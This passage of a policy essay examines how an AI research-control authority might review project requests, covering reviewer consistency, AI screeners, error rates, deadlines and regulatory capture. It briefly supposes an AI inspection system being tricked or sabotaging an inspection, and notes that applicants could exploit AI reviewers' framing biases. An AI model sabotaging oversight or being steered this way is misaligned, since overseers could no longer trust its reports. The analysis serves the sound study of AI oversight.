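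A cap can make it harder to prove that an idea works at scale. Many ideas succeed in small experiments and disappoint in large ones, as Muon's shrinking advantage in one set of tests suggests. The imaging group could not show on its budget that its optimiser would help to train a leading model. But once it published the code, somebody with more chips could find out, so the fourth limit in the sample probably does more than the second.

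The limit on models matters too. In their largest comparison, Wen and colleagues trained language models with 1.2 billion parameters on roughly 190 billion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one such run takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. The imaging group has more than enough computing time for one run with AdamW and one with its own optimiser. Only the first limit in the sample would forbid that test.

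Officials would have to set the computing limit very low to prevent discoveries like these. At the imaging group's speed, eight H100s could repeat the published experiments behind AdamW in about 90 minutes, so a limit low enough to prevent a similar discovery would also stop the tumour project on its first morning.

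## Finding reviewers who can judge the work

A reviewer has to decide whether the imaging group's optimiser would "dramatically" reduce the computation needed to develop general-purpose AI. Some of this is arithmetic, such as checking that eight chips running for two weeks stay below 10²² operations. But it takes an expert to judge whether the method would also work on a language model, and to forecast how much computation it would save there at model sizes the group won't test. Whether that saving is "dramatic" depends on how the authority reads its own rule, and an official who knows the earlier rulings can probably judge that better than a scientist can.

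Reviewers are likely to do worst at the forecast. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested a similar task in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They took pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and asked which had scored better in experiments. On ideas about language processing, human experts were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A model that the team had trained on thousands of such pairs was right 64.4% of the time, while leading models without that training also performed at about chance.

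### When two committees read the same papers

In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, tested how consistently reviewers judge papers by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that both reviewed, or 26%. Both accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

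By 2021 the conference was receiving more than five times as many papers, and its new organisers ran the experiment again. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers duplicated papers at random and gave each copy its own reviewers, who didn't know that another copy existed. The committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed about 35%. Many of the disputed papers were close calls, and ignoring the closest ones lowers the figure to 16%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

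The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

These results bear only partly on restriction decisions. A conference ranks papers for a limited number of places, and its reviewers reward qualities such as novelty, on which people reasonably differ. After correcting for how harshly each reviewer marks, Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of a typical reviewer's score reflected personal opinion that other reviewers didn't share. An authority applying a written test has no quota to fill, so two panels could in principle agree on every case. But the conference reviewers had finished papers with results, which reviewers of a research plan would not have.

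Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often papers submitted to it had been cited. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with later citations among the accepted papers, but some correlation among the rejected ones, so reviewers could recognise weak work but not pick out which good work would matter. An authority that wants to stop important advances in training methods needs reviewers who can identify the good work that will matter.

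NeurIPS reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review. These flags resemble findings that research is restricted, because both are rare and depend on a loosely worded rule. In 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 of the 882 duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers appeared on both lists. That overlap is larger than random flagging would have produced (23 × 22 ÷ 882 ≈ 0.6), but 39 of the 42 flagged papers were still flagged by only one set of committees. The organisers attributed this to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag, which clearer criteria and worked examples should reduce.

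### AI systems as reviewers

An authority with thousands of requests would be tempted to let AI systems read them first. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well such systems judge research plans. A model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers read each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

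The team used these scores to build a test of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had been strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Scores from researchers outside that discussion favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time when set to reason at length, but only 48% of the time at its lowest setting. With so few pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model did only slightly better than guessing. All the other leading models in the test scored within that range. Fable 5 was the only one that did better with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

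The human results should worry a review board too. The researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement after the discussions was 68% in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence, and 77% when the team also dropped pairs with similar scores. A ruling office would mostly receive the kind of case the team dropped, because people with clear-cut projects have less reason to ask.

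The researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. They were also judging which proposal was better, whereas an authority would decide whether a project meets a definition. The authority's task could be easier, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The discussion transcripts show why people disagreed, and some of the causes are easy to fix. In about a third of cases, somebody had misread the proposal, both readers found it confusing, or one of them didn't know about earlier work. A better form and a second reading would deal with many of these. Another 21% of disagreements came from weighting importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which a written rule could settle in advance. The largest single cause, at 23%, was that researchers expected different experimental results, such as how widely a technique would work. The reviewers of the imaging group's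 optimiser would have to make that same judgement, and no form can stop them disagreeing about it.

Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that answered the question shown with them, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points. An applicant might exploit the same weakness by opening a request with two pages about lung tumours.

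AI systems do much better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and a coding agent to run the experiments they designed. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computation, though the margin of error is wide. Each attempt could use at most 40 hours on one H100 chip. The imaging group is asking for 8 × 14 × 24 = 2,688 chip-hours, so an authority could have an AI agent test the optimiser before ruling, using about 1.5% of that computation.

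A trial like this would give officials some evidence to use instead of relying on the applicant's hopes. But a small trial might mislead them, because in one set of tests Muon's advantage shrank as the models grew. The authority would also need an exemption, because it would be carrying out the research whose legality it was deciding.

Forecasting without experiments is harder for the models. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their research proposals with what people in four fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on the concrete approaches. A model with these strengths and weaknesses could recognise that a request concerns training efficiency, send it to the right person, check the arithmetic and search for earlier rulings. None of these results would justify letting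 it refuse a project, or clear one that a person has not read.

### Why most flagged projects could be lawful

Even competent reviewers will be wrong about most of the projects they flag if restricted projects are rare. Suppose the authority receives 1,000 requests, 50 of them for restricted projects. If its reviewers catch 80% of those and wrongly flag 10% of the other 950, they will flag 40 restricted projects and 95 permitted ones.

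The reviewers catch 40 of the 50 restricted projects but also flag 95 lawful ones, so only 40 of their 135 flags, about 30%, are correct. An authority that refused every flagged project would stop more than two lawful projects for each restricted one.

A second review can reduce either error, depending on how the authority combines the two opinions. If it treats a project as restricted only when both reviewers flag it, the second reviewer needs to read only the 135 flagged requests, and confirms 80% of the 40 correct flags and 10% of the 95 wrong ones. If one flag is enough, the second reviewer reads the 865 requests that the first one cleared. The authority could also have two people read every request and call in a third when they disagree.

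| Rule | Restricted projects missed | Lawful projects flagged | Flags that are correct | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 10 | 95 | 30% | 1,000 |
| Both reviewers must flag | 18 | about 10 | 77% | 1,135 |
| Either reviewer can flag | 2 | about 181 | 21% | 1,865 |
| Third reviewer settles disagreements | about 5 | about 27 | 63% | 2,187 |

With two reviewers, the authority has to decide whether it is worse to miss an unlawful project or to flag a lawful one. If a missed project could help cause a catastrophe, letting either reviewer flag a project looks attractive, but nearly a fifth of lawful applicants would then get a wrong answer. Bringing in a third reviewer when the first two disagree reduces both errors and takes a little more than twice the work of a single review.

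This assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. Whatever the first reviewer decided, the second must have the same 80% chance of catching a restricted project and the same 10% chance of wrongly flagging a lawful one. The errors are probably not fully independent. Suppose that 40 of the restricted projects are obvious and the applicants have disguised the other 10 so well that no reviewer recognises them. Each reviewer still catches 80%, but further reviews will never find the other 10. Likewise, if the same 95 lawful projects look suspicious to everyone, a second reviewer will wrongly flag them too.

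The authority can make errors more independent by hiding the first opinion from the second reviewer and by choosing people with different backgrounds. Two AI systems may not be different enough. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a trial in astronomy, a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled 90 items and agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two leading models from different companies scored 0.60 with each other, but no model agreed reliably with the humans. An office that used a second model to check the first could easily mistake their frequent agreement for accuracy.

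The proportion of correct flags also depends on who applies. If people ask only when they have serious doubts, perhaps 200 of the 1,000 projects are restricted. The same reviewers would then flag 160 of those and 80 lawful projects, so two-thirds of the flags would be correct. Compulsory registration would lower that proportion by bringing in many harmless projects. In either case, a first flag should lead to a closer look rather than a refusal.

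Nobody knows the real rates for AI research. An authority could learn something about them by copying the NeurIPS experiment and secretly sending a tenth of its requests to two panels. At the hypothetical 3,500 requests a year, that would produce 350 double decisions, more than twice as many as NeurIPS had in 2014. This would measure only consistency, and two committees that accepted papers according to their number of references would agree perfectly. Cortes and Lawrence warn against confusing consistency with correctness.

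To measure reviewers' accuracy, the authority needs experiments whose results are already known. AI companies have presumably tested many ideas that they never published, including many that failed. An authority with access to the records of those tests could give reviewers the original plans, ask them to predict the results, and compare their predictions with the actual results.

### Boards that already look at AI research

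In 2020, Stanford University began sending proposals from a large AI grant programme to an Ethics and Society Review. Each research team writes a statement of the risks its project poses to society and how it will reduce them, and a panel of academics from different disciplines discusses the statement with the team. The researchers can't receive the money until they complete the process.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, reported in 2021 on its first year, when it covered 41 proposals. All the researchers they surveyed were willing to submit future projects, and 58% felt the process had influenced the design of their research. The survey was small, so the true figure could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data and possible misuse.

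This is an encouraging sign that AI researchers will put up with review, but it is little evidence that a panel can classify research correctly. The Stanford panel's job was to improve projects through conversation, which its members could do without agreeing on where to draw any line. A team told to add safeguards also has less to lose than one told to stop, so it has less reason to argue or hide things.

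Germany has a wider network of committees. In 2014 the German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, recommended that research institutions set up committees on the ethics of security-relevant research, and many universities and institutes have done so. The committees consider research from any field, including AI, if other people could directly misuse the results to cause serious harm. They mainly advise researchers, who remain responsible for deciding whether to go ahead. A favourable opinion doesn't protect a researcher from a prosecutor or an export-control agency.

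The word "directly" would exclude much of what the draft agreement restricts from the German committees' remit. A tool that finds weaknesses in power-grid software clearly qualifies for review, but the imaging group's optimiser probably doesn't, because it can't be used to hurt anyone until somebody else has trained a dangerous model with it. The committees could provide chairs and administrators who know how to run a sensitive discussion, but they have had little practice judging general advances in AI.

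### Who would do the reviewing

The amount of work alone isn't an obstacle. If the authority uses a third reviewer to settle disagreements, each request would need an average of 2.187 reviews. At one working day per careful review, 3,500 requests would take about 7,650 days, or the full-time work of 38 people. If academics did it for ten days a year each, it would take about 765 of them. By comparison, NeurIPS had more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers in 2021.

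Permanent technical staff would be the most consistent reviewers. They would remember earlier rulings, get used to the form and have time to read properly, which matters because misreading causes one disagreement in six. Governments have kept such staff for decades in other fields. Scher, arguing for auditors at AI companies, notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

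But reactors change more slowly than AI does. If algorithms improve threefold a year, training a model to a given level took 27 times as much computation three years ago, and a reviewer who left research then may be impressed by methods that are now routine. A successful halt would ease this problem by slowing the field. It would also make recruitment easier. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level under an agreement, which would leave many well-qualified people looking for jobs.

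Academics who serve for a year or two and then return to their laboratories would keep the authority up to date with published work and know from experience how a refusal can hurt an applicant. They would be less consistent than permanent staff, and few have trained a model at the largest scale. They seem best suited to giving the second opinion, because their mistakes will often differ from those of the permanent staff.

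Company researchers on secondment, who work for the authority while their employer holds their job open, know the most about which ideas keep working at scale, but they have obvious conflicts of interest. The authority could limit the effect of these conflicts by asking them factual questions, such as whether a given type of optimiser usually loses its advantage in larger models, and leaving the decision to others.

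In a fourth arrangement, an AI system screens every request and people decide the cases it refers. Suppose the screener refers 49 of the 50 restricted projects and 380 of the 950 lawful ones. People then read 429 requests instead of 1,000. If their error rates are the same as before and their errors are independent of the screener's, they wrongly flag 38 lawful projects instead of 95, and the system as a whole misses 11 restricted ones instead of 10. That would be a very good tradeoff, but it requires a screener that catches 98% of restricted projects from a written plan. A model's score of 60% on *TASTE* is no reason to expect that. It would be safer to run the screener alongside full human review for a year and see which projects it would have let through.

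The best combination for now is probably a permanent staff that writes the rulings, with academics giving independent second opinions and company researchers answering technical questions. The AI system would prepare the file. For the imaging group, a staff member and a university specialist in optimisers might each read the request separately, and a third person would see it only if they disagreed.

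### The few people who know, and what they may see

Suitable reviewers are much scarcer for requests from the leading developers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, and describes the skills needed to advance it as rare. Most of these researchers work for the companies that would be applying. The authority would also want them as auditors and code inspectors, jobs that require much the same knowledge.

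A reviewer also has to know what counts as an advance, which is hard because companies keep their best methods secret. An academic might think a 30% saving is new when two companies have used something better for a year. If the authority hires reviewers who know this, it has to be careful about the reasons it gives for its rulings. If it told the imaging group that the group's saving was unremarkable because others already do better, it would reveal something about those companies' methods.

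The draft agreement makes the problem worse, because each member state sends a representative to the Research Controls division. An American company with a borderline project could have to explain an unpublished training method to a Chinese official, and a Chinese company to an American one. Either company might prefer to guess what the rule means rather than ask. Leaving secret cases to national reviewers would protect the companies, but the other country would have to trust rulings it couldn't check.

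Scher suggests a technical way around part of this problem for inspections. An AI system would read a company's code and research documents and report to the human inspectors only what bears on compliance, for example that a program contains a new training algorithm. The inspectors would never see how the algorithm works. They would need assurance that the system had read the right code, had not been tricked, and was not sabotaging the inspection.

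Some of the necessary technology exists. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of a Google model that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute reported in August. The two sides approved the code in advance, then put the encrypted model and the encrypted test questions into a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that hid each side's material from the other. Only the institute could decrypt and grade the answers.

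An enclave suits a test with fixed questions better than it suits a ruling, because a reviewer making a ruling may need to ask why the group expects a saving and whether it has tried the method on text. A reviewing model inside the enclave could ask those questions, but people outside could not check its reasoning without seeing the method. The hardest requests would therefore probably require a few human reviewers to read the secret method and promise not to disclose it. That promise would restrict an academic more than an official, because an academic who reviewed a company's unpublished optimiser in March could hardly publish a similar idea in June without being accused of theft.

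## Deciding on time

An accurate ruling is of little use to the imaging group if it takes six months and the experiment takes two weeks. Export-control and drug regulators work under written deadlines for similar questions, and some publish how long they actually take. In 2023, the average classification at the Commerce Department took more than 14 times as long as the rules allow.

### Deadlines and measured times

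The regulation in the eCFR gives the State Department 10 working days to send a preliminary response to a complete request for a commodity jurisdiction determination. If State has not made a final determination after 45 days, the applicant may request expedited processing in writing. Glynn told exporters in 2024 that a determination typically takes 45 to 55 business days, or nine to eleven weeks, depending on the munitions category. The 45 days in the regulation appear to be calendar days, so an ordinary case passes that mark before State decides. Because nearly every applicant can then request expedited processing, the right to do so has little value.

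The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* gives Commerce 14 calendar days to answer a classification request and 30 to give an advisory opinion. The bureau was already missing the 14-day limit most of the time in 2002, and it has since fallen much further behind. *Export enforcement measures see big jump*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives the figures for fiscal years 2020 and 2021, and the bureau's *2022 annual report* and *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* give those for the next two years.

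| Fiscal year | Classification requests completed | Average response | Licence applications processed | Average processing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,128 | 52 days | 37,895 | 23 days |
| 2021 | 3,317 | 60 days | 41,446 | 26 days |
| 2022 | 3,319 | 141 days | 40,765 | 37 days |
| 2023 | 3,700 | 201 days | 37,943 | 38 days |

By 2023, a classification took five times as long as a licence, which permits a particular export. Licences seem harder to decide, since officials have to consider the buyer and often consult three other departments. The annual reports don't explain the difference. One likely reason is that licences have a legal timetable that forces disagreements up to more senior officials, while nothing happens when a classification is late.

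The number of classification requests barely changed between 2021 and 2022, but the average response time more than doubled. In 2023, with about 3,700 requests and an average response time of 201 days, about 2,000 requests would have been pending on a typical day (3,700 × 201 ÷ 365). An AI authority with 3,500 requests a year and the same average response time would have about 1,900 applicants waiting at any time.

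The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average processing time for licences but not for classifications in its main text, so outsiders can't easily tell whether classification rulings have become faster since 2023.

No comparable national figures seem to exist for biosafety committees. Many committees meet once a month. If a committee requires submissions two weeks before a meeting, a new protocol waits two to about six weeks for its first discussion, and a request for changes can add another month. A notice tier or approval by a single member avoids the wait for a meeting.

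### What an average licence time leaves out

Commerce must resolve a licence application or refer it to the President within 90 days. It averaged 62 days in 2025, which the bureau's report describes as expeditious given a 43-day government shutdown. Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, disagreed in a July letter to the department. She pointed out that the average was 38 days in 2023, that the bureau processed 20% fewer applications in 2025 than its average for 2019 to 2023, and that the Commerce Department as a whole had lost about a fifth of its staff.

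The bureau's average for 2024 is 60 days, so nearly all of the increase came before the change of administration. But exporters report much longer waits than the 62-day average. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of 31 technology exporters by the think tank CSIS in early 2026, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 31% of companies had licences pending for one to two years.

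Both surveys probably exaggerate the general delay. CSIS recruited through industry associations, two-thirds of its respondents were in the semiconductor business, and frustrated companies had more reason to answer. The official average probably understates the delay, because it covers only the applications that officials processed. If an office finishes 90 applications in 30 days each and leaves 10 others untouched for a year, it can report an average of 30 days. An AI authority should therefore also publish how long its pending requests have been waiting.

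Some of the delay may have been deliberate, and more reviewers would not have shortened that part. Several exporters told CSIS that applications for China seemed stuck at the final stage until the bureau's leaders settled their policy. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that licensing officers were told to suspend all processing early in 2025, and that the pause lasted months.

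Consultation also takes time. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002*, licence applications that stayed within the bureau took 11 days on average, while those it referred to other agencies took 44. The referred cases were presumably harder, so consultation doesn't account for the whole difference. In 2025, GAO found a more avoidable source of delay. Officials at other departments couldn't easily see all of the bureau's information about an application, so they sometimes recommended denial just to start a dispute, which would give them the full file.

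### Why queues lengthen suddenly

Suppose the Research Controls division has one panel for optimisers and similar methods. Requests arrive at random, the panel takes them in order, and a review takes five days on average, though some are much longer. If *u* is the share of its time that the panel is busy, the average wait before a review begins is:

5 × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) days

If a panel takes an average of five days to decide a request and is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 5 × 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 20 days. At 95%, the wait is 5 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 95 days. The panel has only about a fifth more work, but applicants wait almost five times as long because the panel needs idle time to clear the backlog after a run of difficult requests. It has one idle day in five at 80% but only one in twenty at 95%, so a bad week in March may still delay people who apply in June.

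This standard formula gives the long-run average wait for a single queue with independent arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, meaning many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly five days, the average wait would be half as long. Two interchangeable panels sharing one queue would also shorten the average wait, to about 46 days when both are busy 95% of the time.

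The earlier estimate of 38 full-time reviewers for 3,500 requests a year assumed that they would be reviewing on every working day. With exactly that number, the backlog would tend to grow without limit. Keeping reviewers busy only 80% of the time would take 48 people. A large staff could safely run closer to full capacity if everyone could review everything, but an expert on optimisers can't readily stand in for an expert on chip design, so the division would have separate, small queues.

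Requests would also come in surges, first in the week the restrictions took effect and again whenever the division redrew a boundary. An office that is 80% busy with 3,500 requests a year could handle 4,375, or 875 more. If 875 extra requests arrived in the first week, the office would need a full year to clear them.

An office can lose its spare capacity gradually, as Commerce did. According to GAO, the part of the bureau that handles licences and classifications had 217 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 and 218 in 2024. Between 2013 and 2023, licence applications rose by 53% while classification requests fell by a third, from 5,577 to 3,700. Classifications became very slow despite the fall in requests, probably because about the same number of staff had more licences to review and more new controls to write. GAO also found that the bureau had not made a long-term workforce plan since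 2016, and that its workload statistics didn't cover how long each task takes, which is needed to calculate *u*.

Quick screening could help more than hiring. If a first reader settles 60% of the requests that would otherwise go to the panel, a panel that was 95% busy becomes 0.40 × 95% = 38% busy, and the wait falls from 95 days to 5 × 0.38 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 3 days. That assumes the remaining requests are no harder than average, which is unlikely. If they take eight days each instead of five, the panel is 61% busy and the wait is about 12 days.

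An AI system could do this first reading only if the authority trusted it, and the tests of AI reviewers described earlier give little reason to. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* reports promising results from a small trial of a language model on export classifications by IAPS, a think tank. But it also notes that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one, so a model saves no time unless it is at least as reliable as a licensing officer. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports a more optimistic view from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the official quoted helps run the agency's AI programme. Until a system has proved reliable, the first reader should be a person with authority to clear the easy requests.

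### When the deadline passes without an answer

A default rule determines what happens to a request when the deadline passes without a decision. The State Department's rule on commodity jurisdiction only lets the applicant ask a more senior official to speed things up. It sets no outcome if that official does nothing.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much stronger rule. A company that isn't sure whether its product is a drug, a medical device or a combination can file a request for designation, in which it must recommend an answer. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA has 60 days to decide. If it misses the deadline, the company's recommendation becomes the final determination. The agency can then change it only with the company's written consent, or for public health reasons based on scientific evidence.

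The FDA made 11 such determinations in fiscal year 2024, all of them on time, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. They took an average of 59 days and a median of 60, so officials evidently use nearly all the time they have. An authority that could decide in 30 days should probably not set itself a 60-day deadline.

The FDA also offers an informal version of this request. The same office does the same analysis and aims to answer within 60 days, but its answer isn't binding and missing the deadline has no consequence. Figures in FDA Law Blog's *The RFD Process* (2025) imply that the office met its goal for only about 42% of informal requests in fiscal year 2023. It met the deadline for all eight formal determinations that year. The blog concludes that deadlines with consequences make the agency act promptly.

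That is good evidence, but the 60 days never started for most formal requests from 2022 to 2024. Of the 48 the FDA received in 2024, it found that 34 lacked enough information to file. The share was higher in the two previous years, at 82% and 85%. Part of the delay may therefore have moved to an earlier stage, where the statistics don't show it.

The FDA can also tolerate missing a deadline. If a drug is classified as a device because the agency didn't answer in time, a different part of the agency usually still has to review the product before anyone can sell it. The wrong experts get the file, but the agency has some power to correct the mistake. If the imaging group's optimiser were cleared by default and the group published the code, no later decision could take back the knowledge of how it works.

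The earlier hypothetical had 1,000 requests, 50 of them for restricted projects. Suppose the authority misses its deadline on 100 requests. If those are typical, approval by silence clears five restricted projects. But difficult requests are most likely to run late, so perhaps 20 of the 100 are for restricted projects. Approval by silence would then clear all 20, twice as many as a single reviewer would miss among all 1,000 requests. Applicants might also learn to file long, complicated requests at busy times.

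Refusal by silence avoids these errors. The European Union's rules on access to official documents work roughly this way, letting an applicant treat a missing reply as a refusal and challenge it. But in the AI example, the rule would stop the 80 lawful projects among the late requests. Most of those refusals could be reversed later, but by then a doctoral student might have changed subjects. Worse, an office whose silence counts as refusal can restrict research just by being slow, without ever giving a reason. Escalation on its own leaves all 100 applicants waiting, which for a researcher with two weeks of booked computing time is much the same as a refusal.

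A divided default would suit AI research better. If a first reader has marked a request as low-risk and the authority has not answered within 30 days, the experiments could begin under standard limits on models and computing power, but the method could not be released until the authority answers. The imaging group would then work under roughly the first four limits of the sample conditional ruling, without a written ruling of its own. If the first reader has flagged the request, the work could not start without an answer, but the file would go automatically to a senior official, who would have to decide within a further fixed period or publish the reason for the delay.

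Even the low-risk default carries some danger. The experiments could reveal an 80% saving, and a student could take the idea to another laboratory. A ban on publication doesn't undo what the group has learned. The default's safety therefore depends on how accurate the first reading is, and the authority should withdraw it for any kind of request that turns out to have been misjudged.

### Waiting, and files that are never complete

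Researchers also need to know what they may do before the 30 days are up. Exporters who are unsure whether an item is a munition are supposed to treat it as one until the State Department replies. But the item already exists, and the company can usually keep selling it at home. A research group with nothing to test while it waits still has to pay salaries and may lose its place on the university's cluster.

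While it waits, the imaging group could safely clean its scans, train the tumour model with AdamW and measure how fast the standard method runs, since none of this depends on the answer. It would probably also want to check that the new optimiser works. A ceiling of 10¹⁸ operations would give it about five minutes on its eight chips, which is enough to find programming errors but hardly enough to establish a saving. The published experiments behind AdamW used about 18 times as many operations. The authority could allow tests up to the 10¹⁸ ceiling for anyone with a pending request, unless a first reader objects.

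Projects already under way when the restrictions begin are a harder case. If they must all stop until they have a ruling, a surge of requests in the first week would halt a lot of harmless work for months, much as the federal pause on pathogen research did. But letting them all continue could allow somebody to finish a prohibited project while waiting for a ruling. A group's scale and plans matter more than when its request will be reviewed. A project below the computing limits could reasonably continue for a fixed period if its researchers file promptly and publish nothing about the disputed method, while a project above the limits would have to stop.

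Whatever the interim rule, applicants should not be able to prolong it by filing an incomplete request, and officials should not be able to avoid their deadline by calling a request incomplete. The FDA's rules show why it matters when the deadline starts running. The statute gives the agency 60 days from receipt of a request, but the regulation, as published by FindLaw, counts from the filing date, after the agency has accepted the request. The agency acknowledges in its report that many requests go through several rounds before being accepted.

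If the imaging group went through three such rounds of ten days each and then waited another 60 days, its total wait would be 90 days, but the official statistics would record 60. FDA Law Blog, whose writers represent companies before the agency, attributes these rejections partly to the 15-page limit on formal requests and the growing amount of detail that officials want. A form with specific questions would prevent some of them.

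Commerce's licence rules are a better model. According to CSIS, they stop the clock only in a few listed situations, such as when officials are waiting for the applicant to answer a question. An AI authority could combine this with a quick completeness check, for which a 2001 version of the FDA regulation allowed five working days. Officials would have to list everything missing at once, and after that the clock would pause only while the applicant prepared an answer. If they forgot to ask whether the imaging group would use 8-bit arithmetic, they could still ask on day 20, and the group could reply the same afternoon, but the officials could not restart the review.

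### Research keeps moving while officials decide

Delay matters more in AI than in most fields. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. By that measure, a two-month wait now covers as much progress as a four-month wait did then. The estimate concerns one leading company in a period without a halt, so it is probably an upper limit on the pace of progress under the draft agreement.

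In the earlier example, a project was worth 100 and had an 85% chance of a favourable ruling. Suppose it loses 10% of its value for each month of waiting, because someone else may publish first or the method may become obsolete. Asking for a ruling is then worth about 81 if the wait is 14 days, 69 if it is 62 days, and 42 if it is 201 days. The trimmed version of the project, which the researcher could start without a ruling, was worth 40. If a ruling office were as slow as Commerce was in 2023, researchers would therefore have almost no reason to use it, given the work of filing, and would go back to avoiding anything near the line.

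A slow answer may also be out of date when it arrives. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about 45% in 201 days. The imaging group hoped to save 30%, so the field as a whole would have improved by more than that by the time officials decided whether the group's method was a dramatic improvement on AdamW. A group that receives a refusal should therefore be able to ask again when published methods have caught up with its own.

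Approvals, by contrast, become more permissive over time, because the same computing limit allows more research as AI systems get better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal*, the October 2026 test of models on eight open-ended research problems, found that their efficiency with experimental computation had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued, the sample ruling's cap of 5 × 10²¹ operations would support 16 times as much research at the end of its twelve months as at the beginning. That is equivalent to a cap of 8 × 10²² operations on the first day, which is well above the level at which the draft requires monitoring.

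Eight problems are a narrow basis for such a forecast, and a halt that froze the leading models would also slow the trend. Even if the trend continued, it would matter little to the imaging group, because its plan is fixed and its runs take two weeks. But a group that lets an AI agent search for new optimisers all year could replace the agent with a better one in June and still be within every limit of a ruling from January. Its ruling should name the model that runs the search and lapse when the group changes that model.

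Giving every ruling a short expiry date would be simpler but would add renewals to the reviewers' workload. Suppose every project lasts a year and a renewal takes a tenth as long as the original review. If all rulings expired after three months, each project would need three renewals, and a panel that had been 80% busy would have 4% more work than it could do. If rulings lasted six months, the panel would be 88% busy and the average wait would rise from 20 days to about 34. The authority would do better to keep the short expiry for searches run by AI agents and let a ruling on a fixed set of experiments last until the group has finished them.

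## Keeping companies, institutions and governments from steering rulings

An office with good reviewers and short deadlines can still be captured, meaning that the people it should be judging, or others with a stake in the outcome, steer its decisions. Capture rarely requires bribery. A company can lend the office its experts, and a university can judge its own professors. An agency may have orders to help the industry it regulates, and a government can block a ruling that would help a foreign competitor. Capture can also lead to refusals, because a rival may want a project stopped.

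### Telling capture from ordinary mistakes

In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves their interests. A few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of people who each lose a little. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks took their freight. The limits tended to be higher in states where farmers owned many trucks, and where railway journeys were too long for trucks to compete.

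Stigler thought firms particularly want governments to keep out new competitors. A leading AI company might therefore be happy with a strict ruling office if the strictness fell mostly on newcomers.

Ernesto Dal Bó's survey *Regulatory Capture* (2006) covers later work that puts more weight on information. In a model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, the regulator learns something about a firm that the legislature doesn't know, and can keep quiet about it in return for a favour such as a future job. James Kwak has since described "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt an industry's outlook because they admire its people and meet them often. This would be a danger in AI, where reviewers and applicants may have worked in the same laboratory.

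Accusations of capture are easier to make than to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss ask for evidence of what the public interest required, that decisions moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately tried to cause that shift. A high approval rate doesn't meet this standard. If an AI authority cleared 90% of requests from large companies and 60% from universities, the companies might simply have written better requests. Carpenter's work on drug approval also shows that an unbiased regulator may approve familiar firms faster because it knows more about them.

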